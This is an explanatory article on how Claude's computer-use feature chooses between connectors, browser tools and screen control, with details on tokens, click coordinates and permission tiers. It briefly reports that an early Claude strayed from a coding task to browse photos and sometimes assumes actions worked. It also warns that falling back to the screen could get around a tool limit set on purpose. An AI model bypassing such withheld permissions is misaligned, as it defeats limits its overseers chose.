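# Connectors first, screen control second: how Claude operates a user's computer

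## What Anthropic launched in March 2026

On 23 March 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, released a feature that lets Claude operate a person's own computer. Once the user has switched it on, Claude can open files and applications, move the pointer, click, scroll and type to carry out a task the user has described in ordinary words. Anthropic calls the feature "computer use". A plainer term is *screen control*, because the model reads screenshots and sends back clicks and keystrokes.

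Anthropic wrote in its launch post, *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026), that Claude will "reach for the most precise tool first", starting with connectors to services such as Slack or Google Calendar. A *connector* is a ready-made link through which Claude sends structured requests to a service. With a calendar connector, for example, Claude can request Tuesday's appointments without anyone opening the calendar on the screen. Claude should turn to the browser or to the mouse, keyboard and screen only where no connector exists. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) describes direct control of the desktop as "a fallback, not the default". Part of the reason, according to Anthropic's post, is that working through the screen is slower than using a direct integration and complex tasks sometimes need a second try.

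Anthropic released screen control as a "research preview", an early version meant to help it learn where the feature works and where it falls short. At launch, VentureBeat reported that the preview was open to subscribers to Claude Pro, from $17 a month, and Claude Max, at $100 or $200 a month. It ran only on macOS, according to both VentureBeat and The Decoder. Anthropic has since edited its launch post, which now mentions Windows as well. Users had to turn the feature on in the Claude desktop app's settings and keep the computer awake, and Claude was to ask permission before using each new application.

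### Claude Code, Cowork and Dispatch

Anthropic added screen control to two existing products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. Both are *agents*, AI models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions with software tools.

Claude Code writes, debugs and ships software. Developers can run it in a terminal, where they type commands to the computer, or as a desktop, web or mobile app. Cowork grew out of Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the company expected developers to use Claude Code for programming, but they quickly began using it for almost everything else, so Anthropic built a simpler version for people who do not program. A Cowork user gives Claude access to a folder and sets it a task. Claude makes a plan and carries it out, reading, editing or creating files as needed. Anthropic's examples include sorting and renaming the files in a downloads folder and turning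 screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses.

Cowork was ten weeks old when it gained screen control. Anthropic's *Release notes* date its first preview to 12 January 2026, for Max subscribers on macOS. The next day, Nolan (2026) described it in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* as a general-purpose agent for reading, analysing and creating files. Pro subscribers got it on 16 January, and Team and Enterprise customers a week later. A Windows version followed on 10 February. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* reported that more than 90% of Cowork's use was not software development, and that the largest categories were business operations and content creation.

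That audience helps to explain why Anthropic wanted Claude to be able to use a screen. A programming agent can do much of its work with files and typed commands, but an office worker's task may involve a mail program, a spreadsheet, a chat service and an internal dashboard that only one department uses. Before March, Cowork could reach some of these through connectors, which it had from the start, and could work on web pages if the user installed Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Screen control gave it access to the rest of the desktop. Cowork does its file work inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, whereas screen control acts on the user's actual desktop and applications.

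The third product in the announcement, Dispatch, lets users give Claude tasks remotely. Anthropic had introduced it for Cowork on 17 March and extended it to Claude Code on the 23rd. The user pairs a phone with a computer by scanning a code and can then send Claude instructions from anywhere, in a single conversation that continues across tasks. According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Claude starts a Claude Code session for development work and a Cowork session for other knowledge work, carries out the task on the desktop computer, and messages back the result. Screen control made Dispatch more useful because the user is away from the computer and can't click on anything. Anthropic suggested having Claude prepare a morning briefing while the user is on a train, or change some code, run the tests and submit the result for review.

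It is hard to judge how well this worked on the first day. John Voorhees of MacStories, a publication about Apple products, tried a dozen requests through Dispatch, according to VentureBeat. Six succeeded, including finding a particular screenshot on the Mac, summarising the latest email and adding a web address to a Notion database. Six failed, including opening the Mac's Shortcuts app, sending a screenshot by iMessage and reading a food order from an open Safari tab. Voorhees called it "about a 50/50 shot" and too unreliable to depend on away from one's desk. This was one person's test of Dispatch as a whole, including connectors and file search, so it doesn't measure how often screen control succeeds. At least one failure, a request to list unfinished tasks in the to-do app Todoist, came from an authorisation error rather than from screen control.

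### Two earlier lines of work

Anthropic had been working on both screen control and connectors since the autumn of 2024. It began them about five weeks apart, with nearly opposite ideas of how an AI model should access software.

Screen control came first, on 22 October 2024, when Anthropic announced a public beta for developers in *Introducing computer use* (2024). They used it through Anthropic's *API*, or application programming interface, the set of commands that a program offers to other programs. Ordinary subscribers could not just switch it on, because a developer first had to build software around it. Until then, developers had given a model a specific tool for each kind of task. Anthropic said that it was instead teaching Claude "general computer skills", so that the model could use programs designed for people.

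In a companion post on the research, *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic wrote that developers had until then made "tools fit the model", and could now "make the model fit the tools". A great deal of work happens in software that has no convenient way to use it except through the screen, and a model that can use a screen can in principle use any of it. Anthropic's researchers trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and were surprised at how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

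The 2024 version was weak. On OSWorld, a benchmark that measures how well AI models carry out tasks on a computer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.9% when it worked from screenshots alone, and 22.0% when Anthropic allowed it more steps. The next-best system scored 7.8%, and people generally score 70 to 75%. The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and because it worked from a series of still pictures, it could miss anything that appeared only briefly. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped one recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session, it left a coding task and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

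These results come from a model now more than two years old and don't show what Claude can do today. Anthropic took the developer version out of beta on 20 August 2026 with the post *Build production agents with computer use*. By then Claude could take several actions for each call to the model instead of one, which shortens long tasks. The feature in the Claude apps is a separate offering and had not reached the same status.

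The other line of work starts from purpose-made tools. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024), Anthropic wrote that every new data source needed its own custom link to every AI system that was to use it. The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, is an open standard meant to replace those separate links with one common form. A developer who wants to make a service available to AI models writes an MCP server for it. A developer of an AI application writes an MCP client, which can connect to any MCP server. Anthropic credits the design to two of its staff, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, and released MCP with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems.

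In this protocol, a server can be a small program running on the user's own computer. *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (Willison, 2024), published on the day of the release, explained that each server gives the model a list of tools it can call. A server for a chat service might list one tool for searching messages and another for posting them. The model can use these tools without seeing the service on a screen, finding its buttons or checking whether a window is covering them.

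At first this, too, was mostly for technical people, because Claude could connect only to MCP servers that ran on the user's own machine. On 1 May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Claude can now connect to your world* that Claude could now use remote MCP servers, which a company hosts on the internet for all its customers. The feature was then called Integrations. Users could initially choose from ten services, including the project-management tools Jira and Asana and the payment company PayPal. SiliconANGLE (2025) was already calling these links connectors, the name Anthropic uses today, and noted that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, had added MCP support to its developer kit the month before. Pro subscribers got the feature in June 2025.

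A connector offers only the operations its developer has built into it, so Claude may have a connector for an app and still be unable to do the job through it. Connectors vary a good deal in *coverage*, the share of an app's operations that Claude can reach through them. Until July 2026, for example, Claude could only search and read through Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365. Anthropic then added tools for sending email, managing calendar events and creating files, but access to Microsoft's chat program Teams stayed read-only.

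Anthropic's October 2024 posts presented purpose-made tools as the old way of doing things and screen control as "a completely different approach to AI development". The March 2026 product uses purpose-made tools first and falls back on screen control for whatever they don't cover. Reach is still the reason for having screen control, and Anthropic has continued to invest in it. According to The Decoder, the March feature is partly based on technology from Vercept, an AI computer control start-up that Anthropic had acquired, and Vercept's co-founder Kiana Ehsani said that the team shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining.

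### The rollout after March

Anthropic extended the feature over the following eight months. In the week of 30 March, it brought screen control to the command-line version of Claude Code. Anthropic's *Week 14 · March 30* (2026) recommends it for apps and tools "where there's no API to call". For example, a developer can have Claude open an iPhone simulator, tap through a new app's opening screens and take a screenshot of each. On 3 April, the feature reached Pro and Max subscribers on Windows. Cowork left preview on 9 April, but screen control remained in preview.

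At launch, Claude used the middle route, the browser, through a Chrome extension that the user had to install. On 26 August 2026, Anthropic announced a browser inside the desktop app in *Claude Cowork gets a built-in browser*. It requires no installation and has no access to the user's own tabs and logins unless the user chooses to share them. One suggested use was working through a web portal that has no connector, which Claude can now do without taking over the screen.

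Early users of screen control could not use their computer while Claude was working on it. Gangwar (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Here's how both Claude and you can use the same computer simultaneously*, that Claude could now work in the background on a Mac while the user keeps control of the pointer and keyboard. If a task needs the full screen, Claude asks once per session. Background operation requires macOS 15 or later, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*. Screen control is not available on Linux, although there is a Linux test version of the desktop app.

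Two of the products have changed since the launch. On 16 September, Anthropic began merging Cowork into ordinary chat so that users no longer have to choose between the two. The current product page, *Claude Cowork*, describes Cowork as "now part of Claude". Dispatch no longer takes new users, who are directed instead to Cowork sessions that run on Anthropic's servers.

Company plans were the last to get computer use. On 20 November 2026, Anthropic announced in its release notes that the feature was available in beta on the Team and Enterprise plans, with a gradual rollout to organisations. Anthropic's general help page on the feature still excluded both plans after that date, but the release note is more recent, and a help page for company accounts, also from late November, agrees with it. According to that page, screen control on these plans works only in the merged version of Claude, and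 only after an owner of the organisation's account has turned it on. It does not work in tasks that a user starts with the older Cowork option. Anthropic also labels the feature inconsistently for individual subscribers, as a beta on the general help page and still as a research preview on the product page.

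## How a connector call and a screen action work

Suppose a user asks Claude for yesterday's messages in the Slack channel #launch-plans. Claude can request them from Slack's MCP server, or it can open the Slack app and read them off the screen. Either way, Claude writes out the action it wants, and other software performs it and sends back the result.

### Asking Slack's server

The application in which Claude runs acts as the MCP client and first sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a list of its tools. Under the November 2025 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), each entry includes a unique name, a description of what the tool does and an input schema that lists the parameters it expects. Claude uses these entries to choose a tool for the job. Two users may get different lists from the same server, because the July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol,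 2026) lets a server leave out tools that the user's authorisation doesn't cover.

Slack offers tools for searching messages, reading a channel, reading a thread and sending a message, among others. For this job Claude would pick the one that reads a channel. The client might then send a call like this invented one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
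    "name": "read_channel",
    "arguments": {
      "channel": "launch-plans",
      "from": "2026-12-03T00:00",
      "to": "2026-12-04T00:00"
    }
  }
}
```

Claude chooses the tool and fills in the arguments, and the client adds the rest of the call. The name `read_channel` comes from *Slack MCP server*, LiteLLM's guide to connecting Slack to AI models through its software. According to the guide, Slack can change names and fields without notice, so a client has to rely on the tool list it gets from the server. The three arguments are made up for this example. To fill them in, Claude needs today's date and the user's time zone so that it can turn "yesterday" into two exact times.

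Slack hosts the server and runs the tool there. The server checks the user's authorisation before it returns anything. Slack ties access to the individual user, so Claude should not be able to read a private channel that the user can't open. Slack also limits how often a client can call each tool, although the limit for reading a channel, at least 50 calls a minute, is far more than this job needs. The server then returns text:

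```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "09:12 Priya: We have the venue.\n11:40 Tom: I'll send the invitations on Monday."
    }]
  }
}
```

The client passes this text to Claude, which uses it to write an answer. Claude sometimes needs more than one call. Slack has a separate tool for reading a thread, so Claude may need another call for each thread whose replies the user wants. A server can also respond that it needs more input before it can finish, according to the Model Context Protocol website.

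### Reading Slack off the screen

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a reference page for developers who build their own software around Claude, describes the screen route in the most detail. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic supplies that software. The developer version gives Claude 17 tools, including `screenshot`, `left_click`, `scroll`, `type` and `wait`. These tools are the same for every application, and none is specific to channels or messages.

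A click therefore also begins as a structured call. In the command-line version of Claude Code, screen control is even a built-in MCP server, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. The two routes differ in what the calls contain and in what comes back. On a Mac, the user first has to grant two system permissions, one for recording the screen and one for controlling the pointer and keyboard. The work then goes roughly as follows:

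1. Claude requests a screenshot. The software captures the display, shrinks the picture and returns it.
2. Claude finds #launch-plans in Slack's sidebar and requests a click at a pair of coordinates, counted in pixels from the top left corner of the picture.
3. The software converts the coordinates into a position on the real display and clicks there.
4. Claude gets a new screenshot, checks that the right channel has opened and reads the messages in the picture.
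5. If yesterday's messages start further up, Claude scrolls, takes another screenshot and repeats this until it has read them all.

Claude can send several actions in a single batch, such as clicking on Slack's search box, typing the channel's name and taking a screenshot. The software runs the actions in order and stops at the first one that fails. It reports the remaining ones as not executed, so that Claude can plan again. With a batch, Claude doesn't have to wait for a reply after every action, but it has to choose the later actions before it has seen the effect of the earlier ones. If the click misses the search box, the text goes into whatever the click selected instead.

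### Where a click lands

Anthropic gives the example of a 16-inch MacBook Pro, whose screen Claude Code captures at 3456 × 2234 pixels and shrinks to roughly 1372 × 887. One reason to shrink it is the cost of images. Models take in text and pictures in small units, or *tokens*, and Anthropic counts one token for every 28 × 28-pixel square of a picture, with partial squares counting as whole ones:

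tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

The smaller picture uses 49 × 32 = 1,568 tokens. The original would use 124 × 80 = 9,920, more than twice the 4,784-token limit per image for Anthropic's recent models.

Now suppose Claude sees #launch-plans 160 pixels from the left edge of the smaller picture and 420 pixels from the top. The software has to undo the shrinking:

- across: 160 × 3456 / 1372 ≈ 403
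- down: 420 × 2234 / 887 ≈ 1058

The target is at (403, 1058) in the original capture. On a Mac with a Retina display, the capture is twice as wide and twice as tall in pixels as the coordinate grid macOS uses to place the pointer, so the software halves both numbers and clicks at about (202, 529).

A click at the unconverted position, (160, 420), would land 109 units too high. If each row in Slack's sidebar is 28 units tall, Claude would open a channel about four rows above the correct one. Claude Code shrinks the pictures itself, but developers who use the API have to write the conversion. Anthropic's troubleshooting advice gives a missing conversion as the likely cause when clicks are always off in the same direction.

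Shrinking also loses detail. Each pixel of the smaller picture replaces a block of about 2.5 × 2.5 captured pixels, so 84% of the pixels disappear. A letter 20 pixels tall in the capture becomes 8 pixels tall. If its strokes were two pixels wide, they are now narrower than a single pixel and blend into the background. A large heading stays readable, but in a small timestamp an 8 may look like a 3.

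In the developer version, Claude can zoom in on small text by picking a rectangle for the software to capture at full resolution. For example, a strip a quarter of the screen's width is 864 pixels across at full resolution, so its text doesn't have to shrink to fit the width of a normal screenshot. Claude still gives its next click in the coordinates of the full screenshot. Claude Code has no setting for the size of the reduced screenshot, and Anthropic advises Claude Code users to enlarge the text in the app instead.

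### What a call or a click leaves out

The connector call above contains the operation, the channel and the dates, so anyone who reads it later can tell what Claude asked for and spot a wrong date. The record of the click contains only `left_click` and the coordinates 160 and 420, which can't be interpreted without the screenshot Claude was working from.

Even with the screenshot, the record may not show what Claude clicked on. A click acts on whatever is under the pointer, and the screen may have changed since the screenshot. If a new channel appears in the sidebar and pushes the others down a row, Claude opens the wrong one. The software may still report "OK", because it did perform the click.

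The next screenshot shows the channel's name at the top of the window, so Claude can notice a mistake, go back and try again. But this only helps if Claude checks. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked, and suggests that developers tell it to take a screenshot and evaluate the result after each step.

A connector returns no picture of the result, so Claude has less to check against. An empty reply to the Slack call could mean that nobody wrote anything yesterday, or that Claude got the dates wrong. *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with tools that edit documents. The server reported success for find-and-replace commands that had matched nothing. A screenshot could have shown that the document hadn't changed.

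Screen control may be easier for the user to follow. *API Agents vs. GUI Agents* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches using the example of adding a meeting to Google Calendar. An agent with API access can do it in one call, out of the user's sight. An agent that works through the screen has to open the calendar, find the day, fill in the fields and click to save, and the user can watch each step and intervene. The comparison is conceptual and doesn't test whether users catch mistakes this way. The user also has to be watching, which someone using Dispatch from a train can't do. For checking the work afterwards, a list of connector calls is probably more useful than a list of screen coordinates.

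### Browser control

Claude can also use Slack through its web version. Claude can work on web pages through its Chrome extension or the browser inside the desktop app, which have the same browsing capabilities, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. With the extension, Claude can use any web app the user is already signed in to, without a connector (Anthropic, *Use Claude Code with Chrome*).

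In a browser, Claude can read a page's structure as well as a picture of it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* describes how this works in the version for developers. Browsers keep an *accessibility tree* for each page, an outline of its links, buttons and text boxes that screen readers for blind people also use. Claude can request this outline as text, where one line might be `link "launch-plans" [ref_12]`. Claude then requests a click on `ref_12`, and the software finds that link wherever it is on the page.

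This avoids several problems with coordinates. If the sidebar moves down a row, the click still lands on the right link. If the link is gone, the software should return an error, and Claude can read the page again. Claude can also request the page's visible text, so it doesn't have to read small letters in a screenshot.

Browser control is still less explicit than a connector call. The reference identifies what Claude clicks on, but Claude has to infer from the label what the click will do. Some pages also provide little usable structure. Anthropic's examples include remote-desktop windows, interfaces drawn as a single image, and long lists that exist only in part until the user scrolls. A busy chat channel might well be one of those lists. On such pages, Claude goes back to screenshots and coordinates, which it measures from the corner of the web page instead of the desktop.

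### The cost in tokens

Tool descriptions, screenshots and replies all take up space in Claude's *context*, the limited amount of material it can work with at once. When Claude controls the screen, screenshots account for most of the space used. Fan and colleagues put a screenshot at roughly 2,000 tokens for Qwen3-VL, the model they tested, and Anthropic estimates 1,000 to 1,800 for Claude.

When Claude uses connectors, the tool descriptions can use more tokens than the messages. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* gives the example of a user with five MCP servers, including Slack and GitHub, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before Claude does any work. The software company Arcade quotes a breakdown from Anthropic in which Slack's 11 tools account for about 21,000 of those tokens.

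| What goes into the context | Tokens | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 screen-control tools | about 4,500 | Anthropic |
| One screenshot of 1372 × 887 pixels | 1,568 | Calculation from Anthropic's formula |
| 27 browser-control tools | about 6,600 | Anthropic |
| 11 Slack tools | about 21,000 | Arcade |
| All tools from five servers | about 55,000 | Anthropic |

If Claude needs four screenshots to find yesterday's messages, using the screen adds about 10,800 tokens, including the tool descriptions. Loading all of the Slack connector's tools would add nearly twice as many before Claude received any messages, so a connector doesn't always use fewer tokens for one short job.

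Longer tasks favour the connector, because screenshots pile up. The software resends the conversation so far with every request, so old screenshots add to the input tokens at each step unless they are removed. In the tests by Fan and colleagues, a model that worked only through the screen used an average of 313,000 input tokens per task, even though the software kept only the last four screenshots. Tool descriptions are also sent with every request, but their number doesn't grow as the task goes on.

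Browser control can use fewer tokens than either. Anthropic notes that the outline of a typical page often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot. Long pages are an exception, since their outlines can run to 50,000 characters, or very roughly 12,500 tokens.

Anthropic reduces the number of tokens used by tool descriptions by loading them on demand. At first, Claude's context contains only a search tool and perhaps a few tools it uses all the time. When Claude needs to read a Slack channel, it searches the names and descriptions of the remaining tools, and the API adds the full descriptions of the best matches, up to five by default. According to Anthropic, this typically cuts token use by more than 85%, which would bring the 55,000 tokens down to about 8,000. It also helps Claude pick the right tool, which it does less well once it has more than 30 to 50 available.

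The saving depends on which tools the search finds. Slack's descriptions average about 1,900 tokens, so five of them would take 9,500, not much less than the four screenshots and their tools. Most descriptions are probably shorter, since Anthropic estimates elsewhere that 50 tools can take 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each search also adds a round trip. The search matches words, so a tool named `search_slack_messages` will turn up for more requests than one named `query_slack`. If nothing matches, Claude gets an empty list.

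## The order in which Claude tries its tools

Anthropic publishes one version of the order for Cowork and another for Claude Code. According to the Cowork help page, Claude first uses a connector if one is available. If there isn't one, Claude may work in a browser, either the one built into the desktop app or the user's own Chrome. It uses screen control last.

According to Anthropic, Claude tries four tools in order in the command-line version of Claude Code. It uses an MCP server if the user has one for the service. If the task is a shell command, it uses Bash, a program that runs typed commands, for example to rename a file or start a set of tests. For browser work, it uses Claude in Chrome if the user has set it up. If none of these applies, it controls the screen directly.

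Anthropic's *Desktop application*, the reference page for Claude Code in the desktop app, lists one more step, a dedicated iOS Simulator pane where Claude runs and tests iPhone apps without screen control. On the command line, Claude runs and tests them by clicking in the simulator's window. The desktop list also begins with a connector instead of an MCP server, but the two differ only in that a connector has a graphical setup.

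| Step | Cowork | Claude Code, command line | Claude Code, desktop app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Connector | MCP server | Connector |
| 2 | Browser | Shell command | Shell command |
| 3 | Screen | Claude in Chrome | Claude in Chrome |
| 4 | | Screen | iOS Simulator pane |
| 5 | | | Screen |

Most steps in the Claude Code lists apply to different kinds of task, so the lists are less of a ranking than they look. Renaming a file calls for the shell and filling in a web form calls for the browser, so Claude rarely has to choose between them. It does have a choice with some services, such as GitHub, which has both an MCP server and a command-line program called `gh`. Read literally, the order puts the server first, but Anthropic gives no reason for this, and a `gh` command can be just as exact.

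### How strict the rule is

Anthropic ranks the browser above the rest of the screen in the help page and the Claude Code documentation, but not in its launch post.

heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code* reported that Claude controls the screen only when no connector is available. Anthropic is less strict on the Cowork help page. After the three steps, it adds that Claude "typically prioritizes the fastest method", which allows for exceptions and makes speed the criterion.

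The strict and looser versions of the rule can lead to different choices. If Slack is already open on the screen and the user asks what the last message says, a single screenshot might answer that sooner than finding and calling the right Slack tool. Claude should still use the connector under the strict rule, but could take the screenshot under the looser one. Anthropic probably didn't have such cases in mind. Its example is pulling messages from Slack, which it says takes seconds through the connector and much longer through the screen, with more errors.

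### What "most precise tool" means

Anthropic doesn't define "precise", but the order suggests that a tool is more precise if a call to it specifies more exactly what should happen and to what. By that measure, a shell command is about as precise as a connector call. For example, `mv draft.docx archive/` specifies a move, the file and the destination. A click on a labelled button in the browser is less precise, and a click at a pair of screen coordinates is the least precise.

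Tools made for one kind of work also seem to rank above screen control. For tasks that stay inside web pages, Anthropic tells developers that its browser tool is "the closer fit" than screen control, because it reads and acts on the page itself. The iOS Simulator pane ranks above screen control for a similar reason.

Precision is easy to confuse with several other qualities:

- **Speed.** A precise command can be slow. One line in the shell can start a test run that takes an hour, while a click takes a moment.
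- **Reach.** Anthropic calls screen control the "broadest and slowest" of Claude's options. A Slack connector works only with Slack, the browser works with most websites, and screen control can reach almost any program with a window. Going down the list, Claude roughly trades precision for reach.
- **Safety.** A precise call can do precise damage, such as deleting exactly the folder it specifies when that was the wrong folder. Screen control has a separate safety problem, since it acts on the user's real desktop with no sandbox, or closed-off environment, in between.

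Anthropic also calls connectors the most reliable route. This claim is about results and doesn't follow from the definition, because a call can be precise and still have the wrong date.

The phrase "most precise tool first" leaves out whether the tool can do the whole job. In *Three Ways Codex Can Use a Computer* (jxnl.co, 2026), a user of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, recommends "the narrowest tool that can finish the job", which is a better rule because it rules out a connector that covers only half of a task.

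### What makes the order hold

Claude mostly chooses the order itself. Anthropic doesn't describe any mechanism that makes screen control available only after the other routes have failed. On the command line, screen control is an MCP server, so Claude can have screen-control tools and Slack's tools available at the same time. How well models choose between them is an empirical question.

Anthropic gives Claude instructions that affect which tools it tries. The software company Piebald extracts Claude Code's instructions from its program files and lists them with short descriptions in *Claude Code System Prompts*, whose June 2026 version covered 515 texts. Under one of these instructions, Claude must search the tools of MCP servers that are still connecting before it reports that it can't do something. Without this instruction, Claude might give up on a connector that was only a few seconds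 late.

Claude Code also has fixed limits on what Claude can do to an app through the screen. Anthropic sorts apps into three tiers:

| Tier | What Claude can do through the screen | Apps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| View only | Look at screenshots, nothing more | Web browsers and trading platforms |
| Click only | Click and scroll, with the keyboard off limits | Terminals and code editors |
| Full control | Use both mouse and keyboard, including dragging and shortcuts | Everything else |

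An app's tier depends on its category, and users can't change it. They see the tier in the prompt that asks them to approve the app. According to Anthropic, the tiers reinforce the order by steering Claude towards the dedicated tool even when screen control is on.

#### How the view-only tier affects web work

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fill in an expense form on a company website, and Claude starts with screen control. It requests access to Chrome and the user agrees. Claude can now read the form in a screenshot, but it can't click on the fields or type in them. For this situation, Piebald's list includes a reminder that browsers are screenshot-only, which directs Claude to the Claude in Chrome tools. Claude can then fill in the form through the extension.

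If the extension is missing, Claude Code offers to install it, at most once per session. The user can install it, continue without browser tools, or stop Claude Code from asking again. A user who installs the extension can have Claude resume the task in the same session.

If the user declines, Claude in Chrome isn't set up, so by the published order browser work should fall to screen control. The view-only tier still applies, though, so Claude can see the form but can't fill it in. On the command line, the user may therefore be stuck, because screen control can't click or type on web pages. In the desktop app, Claude can use the built-in Browser pane instead. That pane doesn't have the user's saved logins, so the user would have to sign in to the company website there first.

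#### Terminals, code editors and trading platforms

Terminals are in the click-only tier, so Claude uses Bash for command-line work. It can scroll through the output in a terminal window, but it can't type a command there. Piebald's list includes a reminder that Claude also can't get around the typing ban by pasting from a context menu or dragging text in. Claude Code can run Bash commands in a sandbox that limits access to files and the network, but a terminal on the user's desktop has no such protection.

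Claude can click in a terminal or code editor but can't type in either. One click on an editor's Run button can still start a program, which may be why the permission prompt warns users that access to these apps is, in Anthropic's words, "equivalent to shell access".

For trading platforms, the limit seems meant only to keep Claude from placing orders through the screen, since Anthropic names no dedicated trading tool for Claude to use instead. For view-only apps other than browsers, another reminder on Piebald's list has Claude ask the user to carry out the action.

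Anthropic's pages differ on how far this limit goes, perhaps because the products themselves differ. The Claude Code documentation lists trading platforms as view-only, while the Cowork help page lists investment, trading and cryptocurrency apps as blocked by default. The Cowork page doesn't mention tiers, so it is unclear whether browsers are also view-only in Cowork.

#### What the tiers don't enforce

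The tiers support the preference for browser tools and the shell, but not the preference for connectors, because an app's tier doesn't depend on whether it has a connector. Slack's desktop app, for example, belongs to "everything else", so Claude gets full control of it once the user approves it, even if the user has also set up Slack's connector. The preference for connectors, which Anthropic put first in its launch post, depends on Claude following its training and instructions.

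The limits also apply to apps, but an action in one app can affect another. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email program, and the link may open in Chrome even if the user never gave Claude access to Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening.

The user's one firm control over this order is to leave screen control off, which removes the last step. If a task then needs the screen, Claude tells the user that it could do the task with screen control enabled, according to Anthropic. The last step can also be unavailable because only one Claude Code session can control the computer at a time, and a second session gets an error. On the command line, a session that has taken control keeps it until it exits, even if its task is finished.

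### Hard cases

The published order works well when a service has a complete, working connector or none at all. Many tasks fall somewhere in between.

#### A connector that the user hasn't connected

Suppose a user keeps notes in Notion but has never set up the Notion connector. In Claude Code, Claude uses a connector if the user *has* one for the service, so here it should move on to the next step. The Cowork page refers to a connector that is *available*, which could mean one the user has connected or one Anthropic offers. Anthropic also advises users to connect the tools they use most, so it probably expects Claude to work with the connectors they have already set up.

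Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude should first suggest connecting Notion. The suggestion would often be useful, because a minute of setup could save the user a slow screen-control session every week.

A Cowork user can choose either the built-in browser or Chrome as the preferred one. Anthropic says that if the preferred browser isn't available, Claude tells the user and continues with the other. If the user asked for a particular browser by name, Claude has to ask before switching. The same rule would make sense for connectors, but Anthropic hasn't published one.

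A connector can also fail after it has been set up, because its login has expired. In Voorhees's test at launch, the Todoist request ended in an authorisation error and counted as a failure, so if Claude tried the screen afterwards, that didn't help.

#### A connector that can read but not write

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector can read messages in Teams but can't post them, so Claude has no connector it can use when the user asks it to reply to a colleague there.

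Anthropic's wording is ambiguous about what Claude should do when an app has a connector that can't perform the task. The numbered list on the Cowork page depends on whether a connector exists for the app, but in the page's introduction Anthropic writes that Claude may go to the screen when it lacks a connector or tool "for what you need". The Claude Code documentation reserves screen control for things that nothing else can reach, which would include posting in Teams through a desktop app. The sensible reading is that Claude should read the conversation through the connector and post the reply through the browser or the screen.

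jxnl.co describes Codex doing something similar. Codex read feedback in Slack, changed a video accordingly and rendered a new version. The Slack integration couldn't upload files, so Codex clicked on "Add file" in the app and posted the video that way. This is one user's account of a different product, but it shows that an agent can switch routes partway through a task.

If Claude always turns to the screen when a connector lacks a tool, it may get around a limit that somebody set on purpose. The tool may be missing because nobody has built it, or because someone decided that Claude shouldn't have it. A company might give Claude read-only access to Teams, for example, so that it can't post there. An MCP server can also leave out tools that the user's authorisation doesn't cover. Claude can't tell from the tool list alone whether a tool was never built or was withheld. Anthropic's description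 of the order doesn't address this.

#### A connector that fails midway

Suppose Claude is sending twelve calendar invitations through a connector and the connection drops after the seventh. Claude could retry, continue in the browser, or stop and report back. The published order covers only which tool Claude starts with, so it doesn't determine what Claude does next.

If Claude sent the request for the eighth invitation but never got a reply, the calendar service may or may not have created the event. If Claude then sends it again through the screen, the guest may get two invitations. Before switching to screen control, Claude should check which events exist, with a read call if the connector is working again and otherwise by looking at the calendar.

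Anthropic clearly expects some failures of this kind, since Piebald's list includes error messages for when the Chrome extension disconnects during an operation or doesn't respond in time. But the published order has no general rule for what Claude should do next.

In Claude Code, the user may notice when Claude switches to controlling the screen. Claude needs permission the first time it uses an app in a session, so the user sees a prompt and can ask why Claude has changed its approach. If the user has already approved the app, no new prompt appears. Anthropic says approvals normally last for the whole session, or for 30 minutes in sessions started through Dispatch.

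#### A task that needs a calendar and a desktop program

Suppose a user wants Claude to copy next week's site visits from Google Calendar into a scheduling program that runs only on their PC. No single precise tool covers the whole task. If Claude applied the order to the task as a whole, it would have to do everything on the screen, including reading the calendar.

The Claude Code documentation almost rules this out. Anthropic presents the list as ways to interact with "an app or service", so Claude should choose separately for each one. It would read the calendar through the connector and enter the visits through the screen. The Cowork page is less clear because it introduces the order with the user assigning a task, but its examples include work that combines local files with connected tools.

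Splitting the task this way lets Claude get the dates and times as text from the connector instead of reading them from a shrunken screenshot. Claude Code also hides other windows while Claude controls an app, so the user's calendar doesn't have to appear in the screenshots. Claude still has to enter the dates correctly. If the calendar gives a visit as 2026-12-03 and the desktop program expects the day first, Claude has to enter 03/12, not 12/03, and the program may accept either.

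### How OpenAI orders the same tools

OpenAI has a similar preference but doesn't rank the routes in the same way, because it ties the choice to the kind of work. OpenAI's *Computer Use*, a guide to the feature in Codex, recommends a dedicated plugin or MCP server, where the app has one, for access to data and for operations that the user will repeat. It recommends screen control when Codex needs to inspect or operate the app visually. For example, a user might choose the plugin to fetch figures from an app and screen control to check how a chart looks.

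OpenAI also lists workflows that span several apps as a good fit for screen control. That could mean doing both halves of the calendar example on the screen, although the advice on plugins would still favour using a plugin to read the calendar.

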